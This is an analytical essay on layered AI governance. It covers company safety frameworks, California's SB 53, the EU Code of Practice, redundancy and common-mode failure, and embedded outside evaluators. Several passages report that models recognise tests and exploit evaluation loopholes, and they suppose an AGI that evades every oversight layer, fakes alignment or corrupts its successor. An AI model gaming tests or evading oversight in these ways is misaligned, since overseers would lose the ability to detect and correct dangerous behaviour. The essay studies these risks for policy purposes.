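A mechanism covers a danger on paper if its text or design addresses that danger. It performs if it actually reduces the danger, including when someone tries to get around it. A mechanism can cover a danger without reducing it much. Fifteen of Ansari's mechanisms rest on technology that major providers already use, yet none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari rated even the restriction on where a model may run, a lever in three settings, as adequate against only two of the six combinations of adversary and skill to which it applies. It was partly adequate against two and inadequate against two. Testing has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, so a developer could carry out every required test and still miss a dangerous ability.

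Even on paper, coverage is patchy. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a 2026 forum post, scored 21 laws, company frameworks and declarations against 29 risks, on a scale from 0 (the document does not address the risk) to 3 (it contains both measures and a way to enforce them). The average score was 0.64, and only 2% of scores were 3.

The average is less damning than it looks, because it includes documents' scores on risks they were never meant to handle. If each of the 29 risks had one document that scored 3 and twenty that scored 0, every risk would have an enforceable rule, but the average would be only 0.14. Premise 3 should therefore be judged by the best score for each risk. The post's more worrying finding is that eleven risks, including the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, scored near zero across all 21 documents.

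The scores also show that companies and public authorities cover different areas. Anthropic's safety framework scored 2.3 on keeping AI under control, while the EU's AI Act scored 1.3, but Anthropic's framework scored only 0.3 on economic risks. No company document scored 3 on anything, because none has outside enforcement. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents from the AGORA archive. It found that concentration of power was among the least covered risks, while security and privacy were among the most covered. Most of those documents are American federal proposals, and the language model tended to overrate their coverage.

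Both surveys cover only AI policy, so they miss competition law, taxes and welfare systems, which may provide much of the existing protection against concentrated power and unequally shared benefits. No one has shown that those older laws could cope with AGI, though. On loss of control, *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that present frameworks were not designed for the problem and that voluntary company rules are weakest where they matter most. Premise 3 has very little support as a claim about performance against AGI.

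### False assurance

Premise 4 fails if adding a mechanism makes people neglect others that would have done more good. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a version of this worry in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on large AI models. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which "could give the public a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

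Newsom's message is a weaker argument against layering than this passage suggests. If a threshold misses small models, that is a reason to add a rule for them. Newsom also wrote in the message that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi replied that the vetoed bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Such a law might even reduce false assurance, since the public could see what a company had left out.

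Evidence from environmental policy does support the general worry. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental damage. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. That condition may be easier to meet in frontier AI, where a few developers make up most of the industry.

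Whether this effect defeats premise 4 depends on its size. Suppose company rules would prevent 20 units of harm, a strict law would prevent 50, and both together would prevent 60. Without the company rules, the law has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected benefit is 30 units. If the company rules make legislators complacent and the chance falls to 40%, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36 units, so the rules still help. If the chance falls to 20%, the expected benefit is 28 units, which is worse than having no company rules. The break-even point is 25%. The experiments show that the effect exists, but nobody has measured how much AI companies' promises change the chance of a law passing.

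The effect could be larger for AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in making AGI safe could lead companies, governments and the public to relax, much as the long absence of nuclear war has led people to assume that deterrence will always work. Good results at every layer would then keep people from looking further.

### When a case crosses from one mechanism to another

Thieves could copy a model from a developer in California, run it on rented computers in another country, and use it to attack European banks. The developer would know what the thieves took, the cloud company would know who was renting the computers, and the banks would see the attack. Each could follow its own rules fully without anyone telling the cloud company to cut the thieves off. Premise 5 requires that someone has enough of this information and a duty to use it.

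This premise currently looks doubtful. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* praises the technical detail of company frameworks and the public accountability of law, but finds that nothing formally connects the two. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, describe a meeting of officials and experts who were concerned that nobody had mapped and coordinated the many existing rules, though they broadly agreed that having many was not a problem in itself. Different places use different terms, and some participants wanted a common vocabulary for incidents that would separate near misses from actual failures. Participants also observed that an institution's real job can differ from its intended one and can change over time. A government safety institute might start by looking out for new risks and later move into enforcement, so a developer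 or another agency could easily send a warning to the wrong office.

Other fields have built such connections. Under international rules against money laundering, banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and a network called the Egmont Group links the national units that analyse financial intelligence. Ansari argues that only this kind of coordination allows the system to cope with money crossing borders. The coordination took about thirty years to develop, and governments may have far less time than that before AGI.

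### Nine governed developers and a tenth

Suppose ten developers can build AGI. Nine are perfectly governed and never cause harm. The tenth is outside every layer of governance. It could be a state laboratory, or a group running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no cloud platform can monitor it.

Governing nine of the ten developers is clearly worthwhile when harms add up. If each developer's products would cause 10 units of fraud and discrimination a year, preventing the harm from nine of them cuts the total from 100 to 10. Benefit sharing works in much the same way, because nine companies that pay taxes and widen access do good regardless of what the tenth does.

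A single developer's failure can be enough to cause some harms. An AI system that escapes human control could copy itself to other computers, and a developer with a decisive lead could seize power. Suppose each ungoverned developer has a 10% chance a year of causing such a catastrophe, independently of the others. With ten ungoverned developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If governance makes nine of them safe, the chance falls to 10%. Partial coverage therefore helps a great deal, but mostly by delaying a catastrophe. If the tenth developer stays ungoverned for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe over that period is again about 65%.

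The calculation assumes that governing the nine does not change the tenth, and this is its weakest point. Criminals can go to the tenth developer when the other nine turn them away, so partial coverage may do little to prevent misuse unless the tenth's model is less capable. The tenth may also take more risks if it is behind, as the losing players did in the racing experiment. If its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 10% to more than 65%, governing the other nine would have made matters worse.

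This doesn't refute the conclusion that layering is better than one mechanism, because most single mechanisms would miss the tenth developer too. A stronger objection is that a single mechanism could reach everyone, such as strict control of the chips that all ten need. With the same numbers, it would have to cut each developer's yearly risk from 10% to about 1% to match perfect governance of nine. That is demanding, but perfect governance of nine is also unrealistic. Where one failure is enough, an imperfect mechanism that reaches all ten may well be more useful than another rule for the nine. This doesn't settle whether a central body should run such a mechanism.

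### What evidence would bear on the premises

All five premises are at least partly empirical. We can choose how to divide the problem, but whether the parts are separable in practice is a question of fact. Researchers could compare how long developers test their models just after a rival releases a strong one with how long they test at other times. If testing time fell sharply after such releases across the industry, including at developers with a legal duty to test, the racing objection would be much stronger. One working counterexample would refute premise 2, but there is none so far.

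Premise 3 needs evidence that, for each part of the problem, at least one mechanism has stopped real cases or withstood a serious attempt to defeat it, such as a simulated attack by experts with the resources of a state. Even good results would apply to today's models and might not carry over to AGI. To test premise 4, researchers could repeat the environmental experiments with AI companies' safety frameworks, asking legislators whether they still want a strict law after reading a framework.

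Lawyers can settle part of premise 5 by reading the statutes to see who must pass on a warning. Testing the rest requires drills, in which organisers could give a developer, a state office and a foreign regulator different pieces of an invented incident, then time how long it takes before someone with the power to stop the model knows enough to do so.

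## Backup layers and how they can fail together

Defence in depth means placing several imperfect barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that one barrier may stop what another lets through. The psychologist James Reason compared the barriers to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which the holes are weaknesses and an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. For an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the barriers might be the developer's own tests, an outside evaluator's tests and a filter that blocks dangerous answers. How much protection they provide together depends on whether they fail in the same cases.

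### What a common cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the others' chance of failing, the chance that all three miss a dangerous case is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose a common cause defeats all three layers in 5% of cases, while each layer still misses 10% overall. Half of each layer's misses then come from the common cause. The other half come from the remaining 95% of cases, in which each layer misses a share x:

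0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, so x ≈ 0.053

All three layers miss a case either because of the common cause or because they happen to fail together without it:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

The three layers combined now miss about 5% of cases, fifty times more than before. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each one misses 10% in both examples. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, since the common cause would make it fail too. Replacing one of the three with a layer that the common cause does not affect would work better, even if the new layer were fairly poor. If it missed 30% of cases independently of the others, the combined miss rate would fall to about 1.6%.

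*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how the aviation industry once overlooked a common cause that could stop all of a plane's engines at once. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, and the industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1982, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four. The engines restarted only after the plane had dropped below the ash cloud.

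### Landau's case for duplication in government

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments should sometimes duplicate their work on purpose. The paper begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot used other features of the plane to make up for a rudder problem. Landau thought government could become reliable in the same way. If several agencies work towards one goal, the effort can survive the failure of any one of them. In a later article, he calculated that if one system fails 1 time in 100, two independent systems fail together 1 time in 10,000, and three fail together 1 time in a million.

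This contradicted the usual view in public administration that overlap is waste, and critics of overlap still have plenty of examples. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) cites an official count of 82 federal programmes to improve teacher quality in the United States. Overlapping programmes can also work against each other, for example when several kinds of aid to a poor household all shrink as its income rises.

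Doran attributes the overlap to congressional committees, which have overlapping areas of responsibility and want to protect and extend them. Congress seldom considers whether a backup would be useful. AI rules have also accumulated without an overall design, so Landau's argument is a weaker defence of them. His arithmetic holds only if the layers fail independently, and probably nobody has checked that when the overlap arose by accident.

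Landau's calculation also treats agencies like machine parts, although officials in one agency usually know about the other. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) instead models agencies that choose how hard to work and may disagree with the official who assigns their task.

### How added safeguards can backfire

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of three ways that more guards could make the sites less secure.

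An added component can cause a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail. Sagan gives the example of a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is then about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the two extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing used a similar analysis, with realistic figures, when it gave the 777 two engines.

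In AI governance, a backup layer could be another office that receives a copy of a model to test. The office might find a danger that everyone else missed, but thieves would also have one more place to steal the model from. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by testing the model on the developer's computers, although they then depend more on the developer.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect someone else to catch mistakes. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Workers had apparently installed switches upside down, and more than 100 reviewers missed the error. Similarly, a state office with few engineers might skim a developer's risk assessment on the assumption that the European Commission has studied it, while the Commission's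 staff assume that an outside evaluator has.

The remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people respond to a new safeguard by taking more risk. Sagan explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals, one a backup. The night before launch, engineers at the company that made the booster warned that cold weather might stop the first seal from working. The company's senior managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Others blame pressure to launch, or a culture in which known faults had come to seem normal, so overcompensation may be only part of the explanation.

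A possible AI example comes from Bengio and colleagues, who report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Releasing the models this way is reasonable if the safeguards work. If attackers can get around them, the public may be in more danger than if the safeguards had never existed, because the companies might not have released the models without them.

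Norman adds that dedicated workers get around safeguards that interfere with their jobs, for instance by propping open locked doors with waste baskets. An AI engineer with a deadline might similarly copy a model to an unapproved computer because the proper method needs approval from three offices.

This shows that backups can do harm, but not that they usually do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that Sagan had no data on the strength of these effects. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn shows that if each added guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 5% of its current level, the whole force soon becomes almost 100% effective. Adding guards may also make each one more effective, because guards who expect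 to lose a fight may run away. A small state office might likewise be more willing to challenge a rich developer if a larger regulator were investigating too.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a site that keeps hiring guards without improving its ability to screen them. Infiltrators eventually made the extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. These results also depend on assumed numbers, but they suggest that governments should be careful about adding AI evaluators faster than they can vet them.

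### What the AI layers have in common

Much of what officials in California and the EU know about a model comes from the developer's safety framework, risk assessments and incident reports. A developer that overlooks a dangerous ability will leave it out of all these documents, and one that wants to conceal it can do the same. Sending the same report to several offices makes it more likely that someone will read it carefully, but does little to reveal what it omits.

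Similar tests can also make layers fail together, as identical software did on the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996. Its guidance computer and the backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software had produced a number too large for it to handle, and the rocket broke apart. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a developer, an outside evaluator and a government laboratory all use similar tests, one such loophole could mislead all three.

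This problem could be much worse with AGI. The arithmetic above treats failures as chance events, but Bunn notes that security systems face intelligent opponents, who may find an attack the designers never considered. An AGI that pursued unintended goals and understood its tests better than its testers did could look for behaviour that every layer would miss. Failure rates from today's models would then be a poor guide to how well the layers would work.

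Relying on a few evaluators adds to the risk that backup layers will fail together. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from a Washington research institute, notes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. A weakness in the center's methods could affect all five companies' models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation but exempts providers that cannot find suitable experts.

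The rules also have common origins. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called on developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS finds that American and European rules "evolved together" between 2023 and 2025 through many of the same experts, companies and civil society groups, some of which had the same funders. It doubts that Europe simply exported its approach.

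CSIS names two people who were involved in AI policy in both California and the EU. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and soon afterwards began chairing the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice chair of the code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after the veto. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives governments scientific advice, and Bommasani was one of its writers. Its reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

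This evidence shows how the rules could have acquired the same blind spots, but not that they did. Experts may agree because they correctly understood the same evidence. Still, Downer gives reason to expect that people with similar professional backgrounds will produce similar designs when a problem is described to them in similar terms.

The compute threshold may be a shared weakness. According to CSIS, most of the state bills took theirs from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which also served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law similar to California's, would also have covered some distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Legislators removed that provision, and the final text uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. A small but dangerous model could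 therefore fall outside both laws because its training used too little compute.

### Similar rules with different enforcers

Common content also lets a developer run one careful set of tests and write one framework for several authorities, which makes compliance cheaper and leaves more staff time for safety work. Officials in different places can compare the results more easily.

Laws with the same content can still back each other up if the authorities that enforce them fail for different reasons. California might cut the budget of the responsible office, for example, while the Commission hesitates because of a trade dispute. Suppose the common rules overlook 5% of dangerous cases, and each authority fails to act in 20% of the rest. The shares that go unaddressed are:

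- with one authority, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%
- with two independent authorities, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2² = 8.8%

The second authority is very valuable in this example, but governments can't bring the total below 5% by adding more authorities unless someone changes the rules.

Regulators can also interpret the same words differently. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating backup wiring, but the Europeans read them more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process. A second AI regulator, judging independently, could catch a danger that the first had accepted, although developers would lose some of the savings from common rules.

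Two laws can back each other up only where both apply. CSIS reports that as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models with training compute between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and three above that range. The models in the lower range fall under the EU's heavier duties but not California's.

### Making the layers more independent

Engineers try to keep backups from failing together by building them to different designs. Downer reports that in experiments this worked better than using identical copies, but less well than fully independent backups would. Engineers can also give each backup a different source of information. Some aircraft, for instance, measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. AI regulators could compare a developer's reports with cloud companies' records of computing use, reports from victims of cyberattacks, and the work of outside researchers.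 Some of these sources would still be connected, since Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also run cloud services.

Whistleblower channels give authorities another source of information, because employees can contact them without going through the managers who approve official reports. Of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, only the RAISE Act and a set of voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit lack whistleblower protections. New York's legislators included protections in an early version of the act but later removed them. Whistleblower channels help when a company conceals a danger, but not when nobody at the company has noticed it.

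Laws could also use different triggers, so that a dangerous model below one compute threshold would not escape every law. One law could apply based on compute, another based on capability test results, and another after a serious incident, whatever the model's size. The Commission's power to designate smaller models already provides some of this variety.

Having different people do the same check also helps. Downer describes a Lockheed airliner that lost several engines because the same maintenance staff had left oil seals off all three. Airlines that fly twin-engined planes across oceans must have different people do the same job on each engine. AI regulators could choose an evaluator that does not already work for the developer and keep some of the evaluator's tests secret. Evaluators could also record their findings before comparing them, so that they can share warnings without one team's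 mistake influencing the other's judgment.

Regulators could measure how independent two evaluators are. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to learn how the number of guards affects their performance. Similarly, researchers could hide dangerous abilities in 100 AI models, give the same models to two evaluation teams, and count how many both teams missed. If each team missed ten models and their failures were independent, about one model would be on both teams' lists of misses. If five were on both lists, the teams would probably have a weakness in common.

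A hundred models would be far too few to confirm a combined miss rate of 0.1%, and researchers can hide only the kinds of danger they already know about. Downer notes that aviation regulators get around this difficulty by requiring new aircraft to resemble earlier ones with long safety records. The first AGI would have no such record.

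## What company safety rules do and what laws add to them

Because officials rely heavily on what developers tell them, much depends on how carefully a company examines its model and how it responds to the results. The company's safety framework sets out how it plans to do both. Most frameworks consist of if-then promises: if the company finds that a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain protections in place before going further.

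### How a safety framework works

A company sets a capability threshold for each severe risk, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The threshold is the point at which a model could contribute seriously to that kind of harm. The company then describes how it will test whether a model has reached the threshold and which safeguards it will require if it has.

Suppose a company worries that its model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. It might set the threshold at the point where beginners who use the model complete a harmless practice version of the work twice as often as beginners who have only a search engine. If a new model stays below the threshold, the company releases it with ordinary protections. If the model goes above it, the company must show before release that its filters stop, say, 99 of 100 attempts by hired experts to extract dangerous instructions,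 and that the model would be hard to steal. If the safeguards fail these checks, the company holds the model back.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a company should state its risk tolerance, meaning how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. Otherwise outsiders can see that the company wants its filters to stop 99 attempts in 100, but not why 90 would be too few or 99 is enough.

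A framework should also make clear who decides. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) explained that a Safety Advisory Group with staff from several departments assesses risks and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, and that a board committee oversees major releases. The leaders can overrule the advisory group.

### Why the work starts with companies

A developer has its model long before anyone else does, and some of the danger arises in that period. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor while still in internal use. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Outsiders can't check these procedures without the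 company's permission or a legal right to enter.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. A developer can change a filter on the day it discovers a weakness, whereas in California a year passed between the veto of one AI safety bill and the signing of the next. But the company that knows most about a danger also has the most to gain from releasing the model, and it may be the only one that knows whether it kept its promises.

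### From the Seoul promises to legal duties

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu among the signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that others joined later. The most demanding part, as the law firm Freshfields summarises it, was that each company would state the level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

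The commitments included no penalty for breaking them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, still advised Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

California's SB 53 turned part of the Seoul promise into a legal duty. A large developer must publish a framework and follow it, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it changes the framework significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer still chooses its own thresholds and can weaken them as long as it explains why.

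The EU's Code of Practice sets more detailed requirements for what a safety framework contains. A company that signs it must assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must describe levels of risk in measurable terms, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and leave a margin for error. The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can question whether the framework is good enough.

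OpenAI's documents illustrate how legal and voluntary rules fit together. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own system for evaluating severe risks. It requires a model that reaches "High" capability to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a help page for customers, describes the newer Frontier Governance Framework as building on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU code.

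The two documents cover slightly different risks. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but no longer persuasion. The Frontier Governance Framework covers the EU code's four risks, including harmful manipulation. European rules therefore appear to have restored coverage of a risk that OpenAI had stopped tracking in its own system.

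### Enforced self-regulation

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described a similar arrangement called "enforced self-regulation". In their model, the government requires each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency sends the rules back if they are too lax, and once it approves them, breaking them is illegal. The company employs its own inspectors, who must tell the agency if managers overrule them.

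Ayres and Braithwaite thought that companies could write more suitable rules than a distant agency could, update them faster, and feel more committed to them. All this applies well to frontier AI, but present law contains only some of the model's parts:

| Part of the model | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes its own rules | Yes, if it is a large developer | Yes, if it signs |
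| An agency approves them | No | Partly: the AI Office can object, but a company needs no approval to begin |
| Internal inspectors report to the agency when managers overrule them | No, but the law protects employees who report serious dangers | Partly: companies must assign staff to check compliance |
| Breaking the company's rules breaks the law | Yes | Indirectly: a breach may indicate that the company has failed in its duties under the AI Act |

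The lack of approval matters most in California, because it affects what companies will write. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although nobody knows exactly what would count as a violation. Enforcing frameworks without setting a minimum standard gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to "consider" stopping training is much harder to break than a promise to stop when a test result passes a certain number.

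The European criteria have the opposite effect, and here the two laws may be complements in the strict sense. Because OpenAI uses one public document for both laws, a specific promise it makes to satisfy the EU code could become enforceable in California. The public document is only a summary, however, so OpenAI can limit this effect by keeping the details only in the full version for European officials.

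The number of staff needed is a weak objection to enforced self-regulation of frontier AI. Only about a dozen companies have published frontier AI frameworks, so an agency would not need the enormous staff required to approve separate rules for thousands of factories. Finding officials who could tell whether a framework was adequate would be much harder than hiring enough of them, especially for AGI.

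### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, scoring each company on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice in the group on every criterion.

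| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy practices that banks and airlines already use. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive in charge of risk. Even the highest scores for risk analysis were low, which suggests that no company has worked out how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for unidentified dangers, which may be the most important ability if a company builds AGI.

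The scores depend on the researchers' judgment and on a demanding standard. They also measure only written commitments, so a company that does careful work without promising it would score badly. That would be a serious flaw in a measure of safety but a lesser one in a measure of what the law can enforce, because California can hold a developer only to what it wrote. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks currently work better for companies' own planning than for holding companies to account.

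Evidence on whether companies keep their promises is thinner. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used public information to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero. Some of those 11 may have excellent security that they have good reason not to describe, but the public can't distinguish them from companies with none.

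### Weaker promises to pause

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, using evidence available by June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on existential safety, which covers preparation for losing control of highly advanced AI.

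The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some had made the promise conditional on what competitors did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

A condition about competitors may be justified. If four companies are about to build equally dangerous models and one stops, the danger falls by perhaps a quarter, and the company that stopped may lose its customers and its influence over the others. But if every company waits for the others to be careful, none has to go first. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could then fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its framework.

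Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting alternative. California's law was already in force. It does not prevent such retreats, but it may make them easier to see because companies have to explain changes to their frameworks.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos

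In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. No AI safety law then in force could have required this. SB 53 is not a licensing law, and the European Commission could not yet fine providers of general-purpose models.

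The US government did have a cruder tool, export controls, which it used in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But to use export controls in April, officials would have had to know what Mythos could do, and they would probably have learned that from Anthropic.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If that estimate is right, other developers would have needed roughly seven months to catch up, so Anthropic's restraint could have given defenders at most about that much time. The actual delay was shorter, because on June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

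This case counts against replacing company rules with laws, because the company noticed the danger and acted on it before any authority could. It counts almost as much against relying on company rules alone, because Anthropic was free to release Mythos, and a competitor with the same model might have released it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments and independent groups also test models, but they often depend on the developer's consent. In December 2026, a British minister told an MP that the country's AI Security Institute continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute. No British law required the company to submit it.

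Even developers that allow outside evaluation have usually shown evaluators only the finished model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Under the pledge, they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

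Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October, from the evaluation group METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as such. These terms are better than the earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether, though it did not remove anything.

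METR's first report under the new arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, included about fifteen interviews, and was not paid for by Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

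The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full version. Anthropic refused, but accepted in its letter that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day that a company could withhold commercial secrets from the public and still show them to legislators in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

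OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise in this internal use.

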